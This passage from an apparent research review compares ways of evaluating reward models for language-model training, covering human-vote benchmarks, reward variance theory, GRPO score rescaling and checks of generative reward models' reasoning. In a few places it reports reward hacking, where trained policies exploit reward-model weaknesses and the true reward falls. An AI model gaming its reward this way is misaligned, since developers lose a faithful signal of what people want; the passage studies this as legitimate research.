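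*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that simulated experiments usually use a reference much larger than the proxies, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But all ten of Wen and colleagues' models have the same size, starting point and training pairs, apart from the reversed labels. If they share a preference for confident but false answers, a policy that often gives such answers will get a high NDR. The experiment therefore can't show whether a reward model calibrated to human preferences leads to policies that people prefer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to answering this question in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, by using a large set of human preferences.

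The result is still a good reason not to choose a reward model by ECE alone, but it is much weaker evidence against calibration in general. A fairer test would draw simulated votes from the reference's probabilities, so that a perfect copy of the reference would have an ECE of zero. It would also train policies with a penalty on drift and include the Brier score, which was not among the ten measures.

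## Preference Proxy Evaluations: nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Wen and colleagues used a reward model in place of human judges in their experiment, whereas Frick and colleagues used real people. They trained nine policies, each with a different reward model, had the public vote on them, and checked which measures of the reward models would have predicted the votes. They call the resulting benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

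### From reward model to votes

Frick and colleagues started with 8,000 prompts. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer, and 1,000 came from tests of general knowledge and mathematics. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored all 128,000 answers with each of the nine reward models and built a separate set of preference pairs from each model's scores. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one the model scored highest, and the rejected answer came from a randomly drawn place in the model's ranking. For each prompt, the same place was used for every reward model, so if ninth was drawn, the rejected answer was each model's own ninth-ranked answer.

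They then trained a policy on each set with direct preference optimisation (DPO). If π is the policy in training, π₀ its starting point, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)) ] ).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that an answer's score is now β (0.1 here) times the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy has become to produce it. Training uses only the reward model's ranking, so the experiment can't show whether well-scaled scores lead to better policies.

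For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models, seeing the names only after voting. They cast 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these votes produced Arena Scores, which work like Elo ratings.

The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 1178. The best policy scored 1216, which means it would beat the starting model in about 55% of votes. That is three-quarters of the way to the score of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 1228. Four of the nine policies were clearly better than the starting model. A fifth scored 1189, but its 95% interval overlaps with the starting model's. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176, so voters saw no improvement from training. The reward models used to train those four were chosen from among the high scorers on RewardBench, and one has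 340 billion parameters.

### The measures under test

PPE's main dataset has 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes on answers by 20 language models. The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy on these votes, excluding ties.

The other measures concern language models rather than single answers. Each vote records which two language models wrote the answers, so a reward model's choices give win rates and a ranking of all 20 language models. Spearman and Kendall correlations compare this ranking with the one from the human votes. The row-wise Pearson correlation compares the reward model's table of win rates with the table from the human votes.

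Three measures of confidence come from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced them for benchmarks that rank language models. All three rely on resampling the votes many times to see how stable the ranking is:

- Separability is the share of the 190 pairs of language models that the reward model can tell apart reliably under resampling.
- Confidence agreement compares those reliable verdicts with the human ones. A confident match counts 1 and a confident reversal counts −1.
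- The Brier score treats the share of resamples in which one language model ranks above another as a predicted probability, and compares it with the human order.

Separability is a kind of consistency because it measures whether a reward model's verdict stays the same across different samples, without using human labels. The Brier score here depends on how often a reward model scores one language model's responses above another's, regardless of the margin, unlike the Brier score used to judge a reward model's predicted probabilities on preference pairs. Frick and colleagues say the confidence measures capture "uncertainties and over-confidence within a reward model", but none of these measures compares score margins with human choices, as Bai and colleagues did to test calibration.

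### What predicted the votes

The table lists the nine reward models in order of their policies' Arena Scores, followed by a rule that always prefers the longer answer. Frick and colleagues included this rule for comparison but did not use it for training. The last row gives each column's Pearson correlation with the Arena Scores, calculated from the figures in the table.

| Reward model | Policy's Arena Score | Accuracy | Separability | Confidence agreement | Spearman | Brier (lower is better) |
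|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 66.6 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 93.2 | 0.07 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 64.6 | 83.7 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 0.10 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 62.1 | 78.4 | 69.7 | 76.1 | 0.20 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 59.1 | 65.8 | 61.4 | 69.0 | 0.20 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 60.6 | 76.8 | 84.9 | 89.2 | 0.10 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1176 | 62.4 | 79.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 0.11 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 1173 | 56.6 | 69.5 | 87.9 | 95.5 | 0.07 |
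| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 0.20 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 59.3 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 0.14 |
| Longer answer wins | – | 59.8 | 76.3 | 35.6 | 33.5 | 0.33 |
| Correlation with Arena Score | | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Accuracy was the best predictor. Frick and colleagues write that separability, confidence agreement and the row-wise Pearson correlation (0.33) also had some predictive power, though these figures only weakly support that claim for confidence agreement. The Brier score and agreement with the human ranking of language models, whether measured by Spearman or Kendall correlation, had practically no predictive power.

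The Skywork model built on Gemma was the least accurate of the nine on single votes, but its ranking of the 20 language models was the closest to the human one. Each language model appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so errors that favour no particular language model average out in the ranking. They don't average out in the same way during training, because the policy learns from each pair. Frick and colleagues offer much the same explanation. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and Spearman correlation to choose a judge for ranking language models.

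Separability has an obvious weakness as a proxy, since a poor ranking can still score well on it. The length rule ranked the language models poorly but reached 76.3% separability, ahead of three of the nine reward models, because it consistently scores wordy language models higher. It was also more accurate than three of the nine, including OffsetBias, whose policy came fourth.

Resistance to length bias didn't obviously help in the vote either. Among the pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, the length rule was right 6% of the time. Nemotron was right 63% of the time, the best result of any reward model or judge tested, but its policy finished last. InternLM2 7B got only 46% of these pairs right, and its policy finished third. Voters may have liked longer answers, but style explains only a small part of the leading policies' advantage. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the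 Arena Scores for length and formatting, the top score fell from 1216 to 1209 and the order of the leading policies stayed the same.

PPE's second dataset has 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks. Each prompt has 32 answers from one language model, and the reward model should score correct answers higher than incorrect ones. Accuracy on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, averaged over the five tests, had a correlation of 0.60 with the Arena Scores. Accuracy on mathematics alone had a correlation of 0.75, slightly higher than for accuracy on the human votes, but accuracy on the coding test predicted the scores poorly. InternLM2 7B picked the correct program in only 44% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, but produced one of the best policies.

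### How little nine models can settle

The paper's headline correlation is 0.77. The standard way to calculate an interval for a correlation r from n cases is to transform it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

go 1.96 / √(n − 3) either way, and transform the ends back. For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and the margin is 0.80, which gives an interval from 0.22 to 0.95. Accuracy might be an excellent predictor of votes or a feeble one.

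The intervals for the measures that did worse are even wider, at −0.36 to 0.84 for separability and −0.70 to 0.63 for the Brier score. So the experiment doesn't show that these measures are useless or firmly establish that accuracy is better than separability.

The headline figure is also one of 74 correlations in the main comparison, which covers seven measures on seven kinds of prompt and five measures on five tests with checkable answers. If no measure were related to the votes, about one in twenty correlations from nine models would still exceed 0.67 in absolute value. Many of the 74 use overlapping data and will rise and fall together, so counting the large ones doesn't help much. For accuracy on human votes, the correlation ranges from 0.57 on mathematics prompts to 0.79 on coding prompts, and is 0.71 over the whole dataset.

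Much of the correlation between accuracy and Arena Score depends on the two Athene reward models. Without them, it drops from 0.71 to 0.28. Four of PPE's authors had helped develop Athene. Nothing suggests that they favoured it, and the votes were blind, but the result would be more convincing if the pattern held among reward models from other teams.

Frick and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including the small number of models and the single starting policy. They add that DPO is an offline method. Its pairs come from the starting policy and stay fixed, whereas in PPO the policy writes new answers throughout training. The measures that failed here, such as those based on the best of 32 answers, might do better in PPO, where overoptimisation is a bigger danger.

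### The weakest category and the old leaderboard

Frick and colleagues also asked how best to combine results from different kinds of prompt. They put scores from six categories, such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics, on a common scale, then summarised each reward model by its best category, its worst, or points in between. Summaries near the worst category predicted the votes better than the average did, and for accuracy the correlation peaked at 0.80. Every measure except separability showed the same tendency.

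The paper's explanation is that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. This is plausible in general, but it fits PPO better than the paper's own experiment, because a policy trained on fixed pairs can learn only the mistakes already in those pairs. The rise from 0.77 to 0.80 is also tiny compared with an interval of 0.22 to 0.95. A developer loses little by checking the weakest category as well as the average, but these votes are weak evidence for choosing a reward model that way.

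Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, which may be partly due to how Frick and colleagues chose the nine models. Among reward models that all score high on a test, the remaining differences are small and may reflect how closely the developers tuned to that test. Malik and colleagues found a hint of such tuning. Scores on RewardBench and its successor agreed less well for publicly available reward models than for models the team had trained without aiming at either benchmark.

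### RewardBench 2: one reward model, two different results

Malik and colleagues used many more reward models, 113 in all, so their correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results has an interval of only 0.82 to 0.91. That interval is somewhat too narrow, since many of the 113 were variants of a few starting models trained on the same two datasets. The correlation is also higher because the two tasks are so similar. Both mostly require a reward model to pick the best of several answers.

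The choice of the model that wrote the answers also mattered. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They had tried stronger models, but too many of the 16 answers were then correct, so choosing among them barely tested the reward models. Of the benchmark's six sections, the one on factual errors predicted the results best.

The results were different in reinforcement learning. The policy, again Tulu 3 8B SFT, started at an average of 54.1 on nine tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The table summarises the 17 runs with PPO.

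| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones built on Tulu | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |

The policies in the first row differ by only about one point, and the best of them came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. The correlation between benchmark score and policy quality is 0.72 over all 17 runs, but it falls to 0.21 when one run is excluded. In that run, a reward model with a benchmark score of 6.1 produced a policy far worse than the starting model.

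The method may partly explain the plateau. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training settings, so a reward model that made the policy worse late in training could still get a good result. A careful developer would do the same, but this selection narrows the differences between reward models.

The three reward models built on Llama did worst among the high scorers, although they had given the best results in best-of-N. Malik and colleagues attribute this to their different lineage, but they are still closely related to the policy, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B share a base model and differ only in their later training. A second setting of the penalty on drift gave the same result. PPE would not have revealed the problem, since the Llama-based reward models were 63% accurate on its human votes and none of the 17 was more accurate.

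It is unclear how general this effect is. In the experiment with Chatbot Arena voters, InternLM2 7B produced the third-best policy although it has no connection with Llama. That experiment used DPO, where a reward model only ranks answers the policy has already written. Perhaps a mismatch matters more when the reward model must score unfamiliar text from a policy that is still changing.

The two experiments also define a good policy differently, one by votes and the other by test results, and a policy can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), reinforcement learning with a 72-billion-parameter reward model raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's score by 18.2 points on ArenaHard, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to difficult prompts, but lowered it by 20.8 points on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow exact instructions. A reward model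 could predict one of these outcomes well and the other badly. *R-Align* (2026) also reports that, for reward models that write out their reasoning, accuracy predicted policy quality only weakly.

### Judging benchmarks by their predictions

Researchers can compare benchmarks by how well they predict policy quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to benchmarks of personal preference. The paper's own benchmark has 2,830 questions from individual users, each with a list of points the user wanted an answer to cover. For every question, a language model wrote one answer that covers the points and one that avoids them. Human raters found both kinds of answer accurate and relevant, with average scores of at least 4.5 out of 5, but gave the second kind only about 1.5 for meeting the user's personal needs. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the reward models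 and judges tested, chose correctly in at most 76% of pairs in any subject area.

Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to steer a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with best-of-16 sampling and with PPO. A larger language model judged the answers against each user's list. The table shows how well three benchmarks predicted the ranking of the six reward models.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N, Spearman | Best-of-N, NDCG | PPO, Spearman | PPO, NDCG |
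|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, personalised | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| PRISM, personalised | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy, but the table doesn't support this. With six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead of 0.17 in the first column could disappear if two neighbouring models in one ranking swapped places.

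The NDCG figures look much better, but this measure gives most of its weight to first place. Under the formula in the paper's appendix, any ranking of six models that puts the right one first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. Personalized RewardBench correctly put InternLM2 7B first, which a random guess would do one time in six. It put InternLM2 1.8B last, with an accuracy of 54%, but that model came second in both tests.

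The uncertainty about the correlation comes from having only six reward models, and the paper's confidence intervals don't account for that. They cover each reward model's accuracy, which is precise to about 3 points because it is measured on hundreds of questions. The PPO results also look unstable. With the largest Skywork model as the reward, the policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.04 on arts and 0.02 on society, far below the untrained policy's 0.12 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues didn't penalize drift, so some of these policies may have collapsed for reasons that no accuracy benchmark would detect.

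The comparison also favours their benchmark because the policies answered its own questions, and the judge graded them by the same lists of points that had defined the right answers. A benchmark should predict results on its own questions better than other benchmarks do, so a fairer comparison would use questions from none of the three.

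## Reward variance: why a policy needs separated scores

In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy predicted its best-of-N results well, but was much less predictive of how policies trained on it by reinforcement learning performed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while most reinforcement learning algorithms also use the distances between them. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can therefore train a policy very slowly if it gives almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

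### Same ranking, smaller spread

For a prompt x and a policy π, the reward variance of a reward model r is

Var = Σ π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − V)², where V = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y).

The sums run over all possible answers y, and V is the average score of the policy's answers. The variance also equals half the average squared score margin between two answers drawn independently from the policy.

Suppose a policy gives four answers equally often, and three reward models score them as follows (the numbers are invented):

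| Answer | Wide scores | Squeezed scores | Only the best answer in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| D (worst) | −0.4 | −0.04 | 0.4 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Reward variance | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

Dividing the scores by ten keeps every ranking but makes the variance a hundred times smaller. The third reward model gets half the pairs wrong and has the same variance as the first.

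The variance also depends on the policy, unlike a score on a benchmark such as RewardBench. If another policy gives answer C 97% of the time and each of the other answers 1% of the time, the variance of the wide scores drops from 0.20 to about 0.01, although no score has changed.

### Why the gradient vanishes

In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable number that sets its probability, a policy gradient algorithm pushes answer y up or down in proportion to

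π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − V).

For answer A in the table, this is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 with the wide scores and 0.015 with the squeezed ones. The push is weak if an answer scores close to the average or if the policy rarely gives it. When reward variance is low, every push is weak, because any answer that scores far from the average must be rare. The gradient, which combines all the pushes, is then close to zero even if the policy is bad.

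Real language models build answers token by token, using the same parameters for every answer. For these models, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the reward variance to the power 1/3. They derived a similar result for PPO. Adam, the standard optimiser, doesn't solve the problem of small gradients, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and prompts with low variance still contribute little compared with the others. Three of the seven text generation datasets they examined had many prompts with low scores and almost no spread, and reinforcement learning hardly improved the answers to those prompts. A little supervised training beforehand helped. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to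 reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly. The 2025 paper rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives vanish too. Its Theorem 1 concerns the time t until the policy's average reward on a prompt has risen by a fixed amount:

t ≥ C · (average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this bound tenfold, and the hundredfold reduction in the table raises it about 4.6 times. The bound has no accuracy term, and it holds whichever reward function measures the gain, including the reference reward and the reward model's own score.

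The theorem gives a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. The bound is also not a useful estimate of how long a real training run will take. C shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length, so the bound is tiny for answers of several hundred tokens. The bound also depends on how strongly the policy's outputs react to changes in its parameters. If that sensitivity grew a lot during training, it could offset low variance. Finally, the theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

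High initial variance may not last. Shang and colleagues give a case in which a policy learns more slowly from the reward model with the higher initial variance. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer 94% of the time, bad ones 5% and the best one 1%. With scores of 0.8, −1 and 1, the initial variance is about 0.15, but the policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time and the variance collapses. Lowering the mediocre answer's score to −1 reduces the initial variance to 0.04, but it also stops the policy from settling on that answer.

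### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Theorem 2 shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which a given gain in the reference reward takes arbitrarily long. There is also an almost completely inaccurate reward model that produces the same gain in a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of some good answer. Like the third column of the table, this second model scores the good answer far above everything else and ranks all the other pairs wrongly. Its accuracy is 50% with four answers and 0.2% with a thousand.

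A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. At each level, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad for training.

Theorem 3 shows that the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another extremely slowly. For example, given two good answers, A and B, one reward model might score A at 1 and everything else at −1, while another does the same for B. A policy that often gives A but almost never B will learn quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second, because the second gives nearly all of its answers the same score. The reverse is true for a policy that often gives B but almost never A. Both policies can start with the same average reference reward, so the difference doesn't come from one being better.

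This could be one reason some high-scoring reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiments hardly improved the policy, but confirming it would require measuring the models' reward variance.

Theorems 2 and 3 rest on stronger assumptions than Theorem 1. They assume that the policy has a separate adjustable number for every answer to every prompt, so learning about one answer has no effect on similar ones. Both theorems are existence proofs based on reward models designed for the purpose, and they don't show how often trained reward models behave like this. For best-of-N, Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model, whatever its variance, can beat a perfectly accurate one.

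### Squeezing the reference reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the reference reward. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, after supervised training on example answers. They trained five reward models on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The pairs consisted of the policy's own answers for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, depending on the reward model, and came from UltraFeedback for the rest.

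A sixth reward model was perfectly accurate but had low variance. Razin and colleagues made it by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. Before training, they put every reward model on a common scale by dividing its scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers, ten to each of 500 prompts. This would have undone the change if they had shrunk all the scores equally.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
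|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed reference | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Reference reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Rescaling sets the overall variance to 1, so the first column shows roughly what share of each reward model's score variance lies within prompts. For the reference reward this share is only about a quarter, and the rest is differences between prompts. A reward model's arbitrary constants therefore affect its reward variance here. Large constants increase the overall standard deviation, and dividing by it pushes the scores for each prompt closer together.

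The researchers then trained the policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. They used two answers per prompt, so the comparison is the margin between the two scores. Training with the squeezed reference raised the reference reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, the reference reward rose more when the policy was trained with one of the trained reward models than when it was trained with the reference reward itself.

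The advantage did not last with longer training, as gains from the trained reward models levelled off sooner and the reference reward could fall because of overoptimisation (also called reward hacking). Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own answers were especially prone to this. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given reference reward with less drift from the starting policy.

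The squeezed model is an unusual test case because it gives the policy almost no guidance on half of the prompts and fairly normal guidance on the others. Training with it is more like removing half of the training prompts than like using a reward model whose scores are close together on every prompt. Razin and colleagues report similar trends with other proportions and squeezing factors.

### What the correlations can show

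After one epoch, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.834 with the gain in reference reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.283 with that gain. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.940.

Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative correlations depend on including the squeezed reference, one of the six reward models, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. The negative figure therefore doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the five trained models, the table's figures for variance and for accuracy on the policy's answers have a correlation of 0.999, so either would predict the results about equally well, and only the artificial sixth model separates them.

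Six models also leave a lot of uncertainty. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for 0.834 runs from 0.07 to 0.98. Four further experiments with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, gave lower correlations with the gain in reference reward:

| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (main experiment) | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
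| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, different reference reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |

Reward variance alone was a modest predictor in the smaller experiments, and accuracy was a better one in one of them. Variance and accuracy together predicted clearly better than either alone, except in the last experiment, where the five trained models had similar variances.

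The experiment with different rescaling is a problem for the simplest reading of the theory. Dividing each reward model's scores by the square root of their average variance within prompts gave every model the same average reward variance during training. Theorem 1's bound should then be about the same for all of them, but the original variances still had a correlation of 0.936 with the gain in the reward model's own score. Something else about these reward models, such as how evenly the variance is spread over the prompts, must explain at least part of that correlation.

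The main limitation for the proxy question is that ArmoRM stands in for people. The human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations can't make up for this, because moving the scores closer together would not have changed that experiment's results.

### High variance without accuracy

Razin and colleagues also trained policies with four public reward models. One of them, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for all six starting policies, and its score rose the most in training each time. The larger rise is partly arithmetic, since a policy has more to gain when the scores of its answers are further apart. RM-Gemma-2B was also the least accurate of the four on the policies' answers, at 64% to 68%, and it didn't produce the best policy from any of the six.

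The table shows the results for the three smaller starting policies. GRPO is a second training algorithm.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, reward variance | 0.528 | 0.405 | 0.544 | 0.549 |
| Gain in reference reward, RLOO | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Gain in reference reward, GRPO | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
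| Llama-3.2-1B, reward variance | 0.562 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.644 |
| Gain in reference reward, RLOO | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Gain in reference reward, GRPO | 0.281 | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, reward variance | 0.323 | 0.261 | 0.299 | 0.336 |
| Gain in reference reward, RLOO | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Gain in reference reward, GRPO | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

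With RLOO, each of these policies did best with a different reward model, as Theorem 3 allows, although the top two for Pythia-1B were practically tied. The evidence from the three larger policies, with about 3 billion parameters each, is weaker because GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first for all of them, once by a margin well within the variation between runs. Variance alone would also have been a poor way to choose a reward model, because the best one for Pythia-1B had the lowest variance of the four.

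### When the algorithm rescales the scores

GRPO takes each answer's score, subtracts the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the subtraction alone is the same as RLOO up to a constant factor, so the division distinguishes GRPO from RLOO. In the four-answer example, the wide and squeezed scores both become 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. Low reward variance might therefore matter much less with GRPO.

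The appendix experiments with GRPO don't really test this because they use only the four public reward models and leave out the squeezed reference, which would have been the most informative case. The best reward model still depended on the policy. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was clearly best for Pythia-1B, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was slightly ahead for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For Llama-3.2-1B, all four were too close to tell apart. Training against RM-Gemma-2B again produced the largest gain in the reward model's own score, but not the best policy.

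The appendix gives a group size of two, apparently for GRPO as well as RLOO. If so, GRPO's division by the standard deviation leaves the higher-scored answer with an advantage of about 0.71 and the other with about −0.71, whether the margin between their scores is 2 or 0.002. Apart from the penalty on drift, the policy then learns only from which answer scored higher.

Rescaling scores doesn't make a meaningless difference between them useful. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as a true value plus noise. When the true values are close together, dividing by a small standard deviation mostly enlarges the noise, and removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's updates for a prompt is inversely proportional to that prompt's reward variance, other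 things being equal. In the extreme case, according to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), the update reinforces answers at random and is as large as one based on real differences.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same drawback. Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments and saw no change in the trends. They suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between answers, or sampling more answers per prompt to estimate the gradient better. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) keeps the scores unchanged and uses the bound from Theorem 1 to justify drawing more samples for prompts with high reward variance.

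### Variance over what?

The noise in a reward model's scores counts towards its reward variance. Suppose retraining a reward model changes each answer's score by a random amount. One model's reward variance is then the spread that all the runs share plus the noise of its own run. Two reward models can have the same total for very different reasons:

| | Shared spread | Noise from the training run | Reward variance | Pairs ranked as the average of many runs would rank them |
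|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 85% |
| Model 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 65% |

The last column assumes that both parts are normally distributed. Reward variance alone would not distinguish the two models, but between-run variance would show that the first is more reliable. Neither measures whether people agree with the shared spread.

Whether less variance is better therefore depends on what varies. A developer wants the score margin between two answers to vary little across training runs. The scores of a policy's answers to one prompt should vary enough to guide training, provided that people would agree with the ranking. Variation between the average scores of different prompts has no effect on RLOO, but it helps in selecting training data. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score, the average helpfulness of the selected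 answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

A developer who optimises a reward model for consistency can accidentally reduce useful variation in its scores. If the model gives every answer the same score, a policy can't learn anything from it. Wu and colleagues' penalty on score differences between paraphrases could cause a milder version of this problem, since a reward model can lower the penalty by moving all its scores closer together. The human ratings in their loss work against this, but it is still worth checking how far apart the scores of a policy's answers are.

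Like the consistency tests, that check needs no human labels, but it can only indicate how quickly a policy can change, not whether it is changing towards what people want.

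## R-Align: does the reward model prefer an answer for the right reasons?

When a reward model outputs only a score, an evaluator can check which answer it prefers but not why. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers, writes a critique of them and then names the better one. Researchers can compare the critique with the reasons people give to test another kind of consistency. *R-Align* and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* both do this, using human annotators' comments from the dataset of over 40,000 samples described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). *ConsistRM* instead trains a generative reward model to be consistent with itself.

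### Right verdict, wrong reason

In one of *R-Align*'s examples, someone writes that they froze during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and a short list of advice, while the other explains the physiology of anxiety in a single paragraph. A reward model correctly prefers the first answer, but its reason is that bullet points are easy to scan, whereas the reference reason is the answer's empathy. The paper calls a correct verdict with the wrong reason "spurious correctness".

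Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference reasons. For HelpSteer3 pairs, it merges the comments of three annotators. The pairs from RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) have labels but no comments, so Gemini uses the label to explain why the winning answer won. Gemini then judges the critiques, a role called meta-judge. It identifies the decisive points in the reference and passes a critique only if the critique names them, so a vague remark that one answer is more detailed fails.

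Over N preference pairs,

F-Score = (1/N) Σ 1[correct verdict and critique passes].

Label accuracy, another name for pairwise accuracy, drops the second condition. If 75 of 100 verdicts are correct and 45 of those correct verdicts come with a passing critique, label accuracy is 75%, the F-Score is 45%, and spurious correctness is 30/75, or 40%.

The 20 models tested on HelpSteer3 had label accuracies between 72.5% and 79.9%, but F-Scores between 30.6% and 73.7%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest F-Score, but it had an advantage because it also wrote the references and graded the critiques. Gemini's grades for 53 critiques from another model agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect).

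### What F-Score predicts

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B have nearly the same label accuracy on all three benchmarks, but RRM-32B has much more spurious correctness. When the researchers trained a policy with each model, rewards rose in both runs. Test results kept improving with Qwen3-14B but fell sharply with RRM-32B.

They also trained two Qwen3 models as reward models, rewarding either every correct verdict or only those whose critique passed. They then used each reward model to train a policy with PPO, starting from Qwen3-8B. The reward model compared the policy's answers with answers written beforehand by another language model. The policy earned +1 when its answer won and −1 otherwise, and an answer much longer than the other lost automatically. The last column shows the trained policy's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. The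 starting policy averaged 53.9.

| Reward model | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness | F-Score | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
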